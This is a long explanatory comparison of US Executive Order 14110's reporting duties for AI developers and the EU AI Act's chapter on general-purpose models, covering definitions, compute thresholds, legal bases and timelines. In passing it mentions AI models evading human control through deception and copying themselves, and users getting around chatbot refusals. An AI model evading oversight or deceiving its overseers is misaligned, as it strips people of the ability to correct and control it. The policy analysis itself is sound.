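# Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI Models: A Comparison

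## The two instruments and the parts that can be compared

Executive Order 14110 was a US presidential order on artificial intelligence, signed by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023. It consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, one of which made developers of the largest AI models report to the government on their work. The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and was adopted in 2024. One of its chapters puts binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. Policy researchers often compare the two texts because both set rules specifically for AI models and both used the amount of computing used to train a model to help decide which models needed the most attention. But they are different kinds of text, and most of each has no close counterpart in the other.

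### Models, training and computation

An AI model is the part of an AI product that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a model as a component of an information system that does this using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, is an example of a full system, which combines a model such as GPT-4 with a website, user accounts and filters. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems to provide legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* of its preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

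Unlike an AI model that does one job, such as spotting fraudulent card payments, a foundation model can do a great many, and other companies can build products on it. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, a spring 2024 comparison of the two texts, likens such models to building blocks and reports that thousands of applications run on them, in fields such as education, healthcare and finance. The AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models". Its definition, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces in a database of AI laws, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems. The order used a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for a large, broadly trained model that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

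Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. To train a language model, the developer feeds it a stretch of text with the next word hidden. The model guesses the word, and software compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. Engineers call this method self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself rather than from human labels. The term appears in both legal definitions.

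All of this is arithmetic, and it is possible to count the arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one calculation with numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Researchers commonly estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight per token to make a prediction and four more to calculate the corrections to the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

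The order used a total number of operations for models and a rate, in operations per second, for computing clusters. The two are easy to confuse. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) performs a total of 10^26 operations. In this comparison, FLOP figures for models are always totals.

Regulators became interested in the total because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. But it is only a rough guide. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, points out that the AI Act treats computation as only one possible approximation of the risk. The order's initial figure was 10^26, ten times the AI Act's 10^25.

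### Why governments began to regulate models

When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it treated AI mainly as a product with an intended purpose. Under that approach, a tool for ranking job applicants needs strict rules and a spam filter needs hardly any. The approach fits badly with a model that has no single purpose, so the text changed during the negotiations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the text to general-purpose AI in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament did the same in the position it endorsed in June 2023.

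Part of the European argument was about who in the supply chain can fix a problem. A small company that builds a teaching app on another company's model may not know how the developer trained that model and can do little to repair it. According to Brookings, smaller European firms worried about depending on a handful of models, and civil society groups wanted the law to place duties on the original developers so that small firms did not carry the burden. The Commission also pointed to serious accidents, harmful biases that spread at scale, and cybercrime.

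American officials put more weight on security. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model listed three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities is a concern whatever product its developer intended. The definition covered such a model even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

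Before the order, the federal government relied on voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, accepted them at first, and eight more joined in September. Members of Congress had proposed bills, including one with a licensing scheme, but Congress had passed no statute on general-purpose models. The order's reporting duty was therefore a real change, though a much smaller one than a licensing requirement would have been.

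### An executive order and an EU regulation

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress doesn't vote on it. The president's authority to issue it must come from the Constitution or an existing statute, and a later president can withdraw it. Order 14110's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. In its passages on critical infrastructure, the order only encouraged those agencies to take part.

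An EU regulation is legislation that the Commission proposes and the Parliament and the Council adopt. It binds people and companies in all 27 member states directly, whereas each state has to turn an EU directive into national law first. Most public initiatives on AI around the world consisted of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules. Adopting the AI Act took more than three years. According to europeansources.info, the stages included an informal agreement between Parliament and Council on 9 December 2023, votes in March and May 2024, signature on 13 June and publication on 12 July.

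### The parts that correspond

Most of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register concern what agencies should do about safety standards, privacy, civil rights, workers, innovation and the government's own use of AI. A typical instruction gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, 270 days to write guidelines on testing AI. Another gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on cybersecurity for financial institutions. Brookings concludes that the order imposed no regulation on private entities apart from its reporting requirements.

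Those requirements sit in section 4.2, and the subsections that created them take up less than one page. Even they had the form of an instruction to an official: the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from companies, under a 1950 statute known as the Defense Production Act. Companies that were developing large dual-use models, or that showed an intent to, had to inform the government about three matters:

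- their training activities, current and planned, and the security around them
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers act as an adversary would in order to find flaws or dangerous capabilities

Section 4.2 also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Further subsections required the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of either, so this comparison covers only the duties of model developers.

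Most of the AI Act also deals with subjects other than general-purpose AI models. It bans certain practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as employment, and imposes transparency rules on certain other systems. Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, contains six articles (51 to 56) of the 119 counted in *Explore the EU AI Act*, an online edition of the amended text. Understanding how the chapter works in practice also requires reading the definitions in Article 3, the articles on supervision (88 to 94) and Article 101 on fines. Only the Commission supervises the rules on these models, through a department called the AI Office, whereas national authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems.

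In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It rewrote only one paragraph of Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models. That paragraph, Article 56(6), concerns how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice. The model rules now apply before the high-risk requirements, even though legislators added the model rules late in the process and the high-risk requirements were central to the original proposal.

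### Two tiers of duties in the AI Act

Chapter V places its duties on the provider. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or for free. The duties come in two tiers.

The basic tier applies to all general-purpose models, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source releases. A provider must draw up technical documentation and keep it current. *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Article 53, requires this documentation to include the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and requires the provider to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must give separate information to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they can meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for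 complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which are general-purpose models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models or that the Commission designates as equivalent. Their providers must meet the basic tier's obligations as well as those in Article 55, which Springlex's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The European Commission's official summary, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, also lists a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

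The order had only one tier for models, which corresponds to the upper tier of the EU's rules, for models with systemic risk. Smith and colleagues find that the American reporting requirements "dovetail" with the EU's rules for that tier, which is fair on subject matter, since both cover testing and security. The EU's basic tier has no real equivalent in section 4.2 of the order, which did not require developers to adopt a copyright policy, publish anything about their training data or give information to the businesses that used their models.

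### Timeline

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), became part of EU law when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, collected the reports required by the executive order.

| Date | United States | European Union |
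|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the order | |
| 9 December 2023 | | Parliament and Council reach agreement on the Act |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS surveys developers | |
| 1 August 2024 | | AI Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes a rule for regular reporting | |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | |
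| 2 August 2025 | | Duties on model providers begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | | Amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | | Commission gains the power to enforce the model duties |

The BIS survey came two days before the order's 90-day deadline for the Secretary of Commerce. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The AI Act was in force for almost six of those months, but its duties on model providers only began to apply more than six months after the order was revoked, so no developer ever had to satisfy both sets of duties at once.

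This affects how far readers can rely on comparisons written in 2024. Brookings published its comparison before the AI Act was formally adopted, and a policy officer at the AI Office co-wrote it. In August 2024 Smith and colleagues described the most advanced public models as already subject to the EU's systemic-risk provisions, a year before the duties in those provisions applied to anyone. Both pieces are useful on what the texts required, but neither could draw on experience of the European rules in operation. By the time that experience began to accumulate, no American duties under the order remained to compare it with.

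## Where each duty got its legal force

The US and EU duties were both mandatory, as their penalties and enforcement powers show, but they differed in who could impose and remove them. In the United States, a president and one of his departments created the reporting duty under a 1950 statute, and the next president ended it in a day. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council created the duties on model providers by legislation, and both institutions would have to agree to repeal them.

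### The statute behind the order

The order began by citing the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, which is enough to instruct federal agencies. To make a private company hand over information, a president usually needs a statute, and for this the order relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the Truman administration could steer industry toward military needs. The power to demand information survived past 1953, when, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the most drastic of the original powers expire, including those to requisition property and to set prices and wages.

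That power is in section 705, codified at section 4555 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It lets the president obtain information from "any person", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Each demand must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, but the president judges whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can serve its defense. The industrial base is, roughly, the companies that can supply what the country needs for its defense.

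Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines an inquiry's scope and purpose before it starts, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully failing to do what section 705 requires is also a crime.

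### How the power reached the companies

Section 705 gives the power to the president, who does not personally send questionnaires to software companies. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collected the reports, described most of the intermediate steps in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). In order, they were:

1. Congress gave the president the power to require reports, in section 705.
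2. In 2012, Executive Order 13603 delegated that power to the Department of Commerce, and the department passed it on to BIS.
3. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models.
4. On 26 January 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models.
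5. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reporting regular.

Only the survey placed a duty on any company. The order required the Secretary to survey one industry by a deadline. It probably gave the Secretary no power that the department lacked, because BIS already surveyed American industry under the 2012 delegation.

When President Trump revoked the order, he removed the command at step 3, but section 705 and the 2012 delegation did not depend on it. A later administration could therefore survey AI developers again without a new law, provided that section 705 was still in force.

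### A compulsory survey and an unfinished rule

Reporting under the order was compulsory. BIS described its survey as mandatory, and a company that willfully refused to answer risked prosecution. People sometimes mistake the order for a voluntary one, understandably, because the White House commitments of July 2023 were voluntary and much of the order's work on standards led to guidelines that nobody had to follow. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a later order that did set up a voluntary scheme. Trump signed it in June 2026, and it asks developers to let the government examine new models before wider release.

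Still, the duty was narrower than the order's wording suggests. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but a survey is a request to particular recipients at a particular time. Companies that BIS had not identified received no survey, and the survey did not oblige recipients to report models they planned later.

The proposed rule would have filled both gaps. It would have added section 702.7 to BIS's regulations on industrial surveys, requiring any American company or person who met the technical conditions to notify BIS each quarter without being asked. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only changes since then.

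However, a proposed rule is not binding. An American agency normally has to publish a draft and invite comments before it can issue a final rule that companies must follow. Comments on this draft closed on 11 October 2024. BIS then had a little over three months before the change of president and did not finish the rule. When the order was revoked, the continuing duty existed only as an instruction to the Secretary and a draft regulation.

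The draft lost most of its purpose when the order it was meant to carry out was revoked. No developer has to comply with it, whether or not BIS formally withdraws it. A revived duty might be based on the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, which BIS cited in the draft as authority alongside the order.

### The argument for using a defense statute

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act dates from an era of steel and aircraft production, so BIS had to explain why it covered chatbots and similar AI models. Its argument in the Federal Register starts from the statute, which allows studies of whether the industrial base can support the national defense. The Act defines national defense broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, space and help with a foreign nation's critical infrastructure. It also treats the international competitiveness of American industry as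 a factor in the country's ability to defend itself.

BIS also pointed out that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and easier to maneuver. Makers of satellites and cameras use them to capture signals and remove noise, and cybersecurity firms use them to respond to attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all these products further. Since governments and industries elsewhere are working to build such models into their own defenses, BIS concluded that American suppliers would have to do the same to stay competitive.

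BIS then derived a need for each type of information in the order:

- **Availability.** The government must know who is developing these models, and with what hardware, to decide whether it should stimulate development.
- **Reliability.** A model that behaves unpredictably inside military equipment could injure or kill people, so the government must know how developers train and test their models.
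- **Security.** An enemy might disable or manipulate a model that a supplier relies on, so the government must know how developers protect it.
- **Misuse.** Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons, so the government needs the results of red-team tests to judge whether to invest in countermeasures.

BIS concluded from this that it had to conduct an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry" and that it could require developers to supply the information it needed for this.

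The wording of section 705 gives this argument a good deal of support. The power extends to "any person", so it covers a chatbot developer with no defense contract. The president has discretion over what is necessary. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which normally means that studies are only one example of what the president may require. The section also doesn't limit a study to a single round of questions.

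The factual premise is weaker. To show that defense suppliers use AI, BIS cited web pages and announcements from six companies about their own products, including Shield AI's AI-piloted aircraft and Northrop Grumman's work on navigation without GPS. These sources are decent evidence that the defense industry uses AI of some kind, but they do not establish that it depends on very large general-purpose models. BIS wrote only that such models "could" improve the products.

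In the same notice, BIS explained that the rule would not burden small businesses because the order's computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If almost nobody was using a model above the threshold, defense suppliers could hardly depend on such models yet, so the claim of dependence was a forecast. It may have been a good forecast, and a study of industrial capability can reasonably look ahead, but a skeptical judge might have wanted more evidence of the future need.

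### The objection that this was not an industry study

A critic can grant that AI matters to defense and still object that continuous safety reporting is not a study of the industrial base. According to the same notice, most ordinary BIS surveys collect information on matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending, to benchmark an industry's performance and draw attention to declining manufacturing capacity. Such a survey has a definite question, and BIS can finish it. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing (3D printing) across the defense industrial base.

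Under the draft AI rule, a company would have reported every quarter for as long as it met the conditions. BIS could also have asked about matters beyond the topics in the draft, since it described those topics as a minimum. Such open-ended reporting is hard to reconcile with section 705, which requires the scope and purpose of an inquiry to be defined first. A purpose as broad as keeping informed about AI safety would make that requirement nearly meaningless.

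A related difficulty is that the reports covered what a safety regulator would ask for, such as red-team results on whether a model can copy itself or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Congress had not created such a regulator for AI models. On this view, the president used a power to study suppliers in order to supervise a technology, and cited defense for legal convenience.

BIS answered by tying each question to a possible decision about the industrial base, such as whether to fund safer models or better defenses. It also treated the reporting administratively as a survey. The draft would have gone into the part of the regulations titled "Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections", and BIS planned to rely on an existing approval for industrial surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which protects people from penalties for ignoring federal questionnaires that lack such an approval.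 But this classification did not make the duty a survey, and the draft section's own heading referred to "on-going reporting".

The January 2024 survey had a stronger legal basis than the quarterly rule would have had. It questioned the industry's leading firms once, which is close to what Congress described in 2003, even if some of the questions were unusual. The quarterly rule would have placed an open-ended duty on anyone who crossed a technical threshold, which is much closer to regulation.

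In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. He objects mainly to subsidies, but he blames an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", and BIS also needed a broad definition.

BIS cited no court decision to support its reading of section 705. A developer could have brought that reading before a court in two main ways, either by refusing to answer the survey and forcing the government to seek an order, or by suing once BIS published a final rule. Judges generally review only final rules, and BIS never finalized the quarterly duty, so no court could strike it down or uphold it.

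If BIS had finished the rule, courts would also have been less deferential to it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to decide the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable one. The government could still have cited the words "in his discretion", since the Court accepted that Congress may expressly leave some choices to the executive.

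### The European legal basis

The EU faced its own version of this problem, because it can legislate only where its member states have given it power in the treaties. No treaty article covers AI. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonize national laws for the sake of the internal market. The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital can move freely between member states. (The Act also relies on Article 16, about personal data, for its restrictions on certain police uses of AI such as remote biometric identification.)

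The argument for using Article 114 is that a single EU regulation prevents the trade barriers that separate national rules for AI models would create. If every member state wrote its own rules, a provider could face 27 different sets of testing and documentation requirements. Some providers would keep their models out of some countries, and companies that build on those models would have trouble selling across borders.

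An objection similar to the American one could be raised against the AI Act, because its duties for models with systemic risk exist to prevent serious harm, and easier trade looks like a secondary benefit. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such an objection in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. It held that a measure under Article 114's predecessor must genuinely improve the working of the internal market. A ban on posters, for instance, did nothing to help trade in newspapers or magazines. The Court added that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify EU action.

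But Article 114 deals with safety much more directly than section 705 does. Its third paragraph requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health, safety, the environment or consumers. In the tobacco case the Court also accepted that protecting public health can be a decisive reason for a measure, as long as the measure serves the internal market. Diverging national rules would be an obstacle for a provider offering its model across the EU, so Chapter V fits well within Article 114. The EU's lawyers could present model testing as a safety measure, whereas BIS had to justify even its questions about biological weapons as research into the defense industry.

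Neither the United States nor the EU could easily have used the other's legal basis. The American duty depended on national defense, whereas the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Binding articles, guidelines and a voluntary code

EU regulations bind companies directly under Article 288 of the same treaty. Article 53 of the AI Act is accordingly addressed to "providers of general-purpose AI models" and lists what they must do, whereas the order was addressed to a member of the president's cabinet. Providers' duties under the Act therefore do not depend on an official sending a survey or finishing a rule. They applied from 2 August 2025, the date legislators set in the Act.

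The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how it understands terms such as "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" do not bind companies, and the Court of Justice can disagree with them. They are still worth following closely, because the Commission supervises the model rules and EU courts expect it to apply its own guidelines consistently or justify departing from them.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the AI Office organized. Signing gives a provider a recognized way to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but this did not exempt it from the articles.

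The word "voluntary" causes confusion in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, a provider that declines the code must still follow the law that the code helps it comply with. No such law backed the American commitments of July 2023, and companies could have abandoned them without breaching any duty to report to the government. The survey of January 2024 imposed that duty on the companies that received it.

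### How each can end

Each document depends on a different institution for its survival:

| Document | Binding on developers? | Who can end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Only when an official uses it to make a demand | Congress |
| Executive Order 14110 | Not directly | The president |
| BIS survey, January 2024 | Yes, for its recipients | BIS |
| BIS proposed rule, September 2024 | No | BIS |
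| AI Act, Chapter V | Yes | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | No | Commission |
| Code of Practice, July 2025 | No | Its drafters, in a process run by the AI Office |

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked dozens of other Biden measures. The Congressional Research Service gives the new order's title as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Trump needed no vote in Congress and no public comment period. Three days later he signed another order, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy.

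A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency generally has to repeal a rule through the same steps it used to make it, and give reasons that a court can examine. The new administration could have quickly stopped enforcing the rule, but the duty would have remained law for months at least. Because BIS did not finish the rule in time, the revocation was much more complete.

A company that had willfully ignored the survey could, in principle, still have faced charges after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Under section 706 of the Defense Production Act, the end of a rule or order does not prevent prosecution for an offense committed while it was in force.

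Section 705 has outlived the order, but it needs regular renewal. The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, and Taxpayers for Common Sense count at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress has also missed the date at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The renewals since then have been short:

- In November 2025, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains.
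- In December 2025, it extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), an update of the same briefing.
- In September 2026, it moved the date to 11 December 2026, in a spending bill whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* reports.

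The president might keep the power to demand reports even if the Act lapsed. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the power would last until December 2028 if the Act expired on 11 December 2026. However, section 705 is not among the four sections that, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress exempted from the expiry date, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires with it. But the extension would then never have any effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make a phrase useless.

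The AI Act has no expiry date. The Commission must propose any change, and Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text. Parliament decides by majority vote and the Council by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither a single government nor a new Commission president can repeal the Act alone. The Court of Justice could annul all or part of it, but only on legal grounds.

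The Act can still be amended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. Parliament and the Council adopted their version as an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the proposal. That is fast for EU legislation, but they had reason to hurry, since many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

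The amendments postponed that date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, they postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did not change the duties on model providers in Articles 53 and 55, since the only paragraph of Chapter V they rewrote concerns codes of practice. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties six days after the amendments entered into force, on the date legislators had set in 2024.

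## Which models and which developers are covered

The order applied to companies building models that could threaten American security, even if the companies never released them. Chapter V of the AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, even if the models are harmless, and adds duties for the most capable ones. Many leading models fit both descriptions, but each text covers some models and companies that the other does not.

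### The order's definition

According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model was an AI model that:

- had learned from broad training data
- generally used self-supervision
- contained at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights)
- was applicable across a wide range of contexts
- performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or would do so after an easy modification

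A model had to meet all of these conditions, although the word "generally" suggests that self-supervision was typical rather than essential.

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks, involving weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control, and set a fairly high bar for the first two. For weapons, a model had to lower the barrier "substantially" for non-experts, so repeating facts from a chemistry textbook would not have been enough. For hacking, it had to enable powerful attacks on a wide range of targets. The words "such as" before the list left room for other dangers.

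The definition applied to a model regardless of its safeguards. This makes sense for a reporting rule, because users often find ways around a chatbot's refusals, and a thief who steals the weights can train the refusals away. The definition also counted abilities that a model did not yet show if it could be "easily modified" to show them, but the order did not define "easily".

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions that, together with the definition, would determine which models companies had to report. Until then, the Secretary was to require reports on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences.

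It is unclear whether such a model also had to meet the definition. The reporting duty referred to dual-use foundation models, and BIS wrote in the Federal Register that its draft rule was meant for dual-use models that met the technical conditions. But the draft required notice of "any AI model training run" above the threshold. The lower threshold for biology also suggests a test based on computation alone, since a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data". Such a test would also have been easier to apply, because a developer can't be sure before training how well a model will perform dangerous tasks.

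### The AI Act's two categories

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into other systems. The definition gives self-supervised training on a large amount of data as an example of how developers make such models, not as a condition. It sets no minimum size and does not mention danger. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

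"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model passes if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. If the result doesn't match the model's actual abilities, the classification is based on those abilities. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes the test because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe. The Commission also excludes models that can only play chess or simulate the weather, even if they were trained with 10^24 FLOP.

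The European definition covers much smaller models than the American one did. The Commission based its test partly on recital 98 of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The order's minimum parameter count was at least ten times higher.

A general-purpose model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the Act presumes such capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission may also designate a model for the tier if it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

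The Commission writes in its guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" under the AI Act to change as models improve. The order's definition did not compare a model with others, so a model that could help a novice build a weapon met it regardless of how many better models existed.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts who support enforcement (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, The Brussels Times).

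The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of them and gives the quality or size of the training data as one example. The copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists the number of business users and end users, the types of input and output, and the model's level of autonomy. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

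The Act considers a model's number of users, which the order's definition did not. A widely used model could spread a fault through thousands of products even if it were not especially capable, and Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. But it is uncertain how far the Commission could rely on impact alone, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

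The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early October 2026.

### Security and systemic risk

The order's list of harms included threats to national economic security and national public health, as well as weapons and hacking. The AI Act's list, in Article 3(65), is wider and covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

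The Brussels Times lists the main systemic risks that providers must address. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offense and loss of control closely match the order's three examples. The list also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which were not among the order's examples.

If a highly capable model gave worse legal advice to members of one ethnic group, and thousands of companies built it into their products, its provider might have to treat this as a systemic risk in the EU. The flaw would not have made the model a dual-use foundation model under the order, which addressed discrimination in other sections.

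Under Article 3(65), a risk from a model is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The emphasis on the market fits the Act's legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

The Act's longer list of harms also has less effect on which models it covers than one might expect. A model normally enters the upper tier because of its capabilities, and its provider then has to assess the risks. The order, by contrast, included dangerous ability in its definition of the models it covered.

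### American developers and European suppliers

The order placed its model-reporting duty on "companies", without saying where they had to be. BIS answered that question in its draft rule of September 2024, which would have applied to "covered U.S. persons". These were:

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents
- organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches
- individuals located in the United States

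In the draft, "company" also included universities and research centers. Even so, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time.

A company formed under foreign law was not a covered person, and the draft did not mention foreign subsidiaries of American firms. But it included American citizens anywhere in the world. Read literally, it might have required an American engineer at a foreign laboratory to notify BIS of a training run, although BIS may not have intended that.

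The EU AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". This wording is from Article 2(1)(a) as it appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

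A provider can place a model on the market in many ways, including through a download, a cloud service, a mobile app or a website chatbot. The supply must be part of a commercial activity. If a company uploads its model to an online repository, the Commission regards the company, not the repository's host, as the provider.

### Five hard cases

The table gives the most likely result for five kinds of model that do not fit the definitions neatly. The American column combines the order with the BIS draft, which never became binding.

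| Model | United States, before revocation | AI Act, Chapter V |
|---|---|---|
| Used only inside its developer's company | Yes, above the computing threshold | Unsettled, depends on the use |
| Open-weight, with systemic risk | Yes, above the computing threshold | Yes, both tiers |
| Fine-tuned by another company | Unsettled under the order; rarely under the draft | Rarely creates duties for the company that fine-tunes it |
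| Small, with a dangerous skill | No, except for some biological models | Only if general-purpose; upper tier uncertain |
| Chinese, offered in Europe | Usually no | Yes |

### A model that stays inside the company

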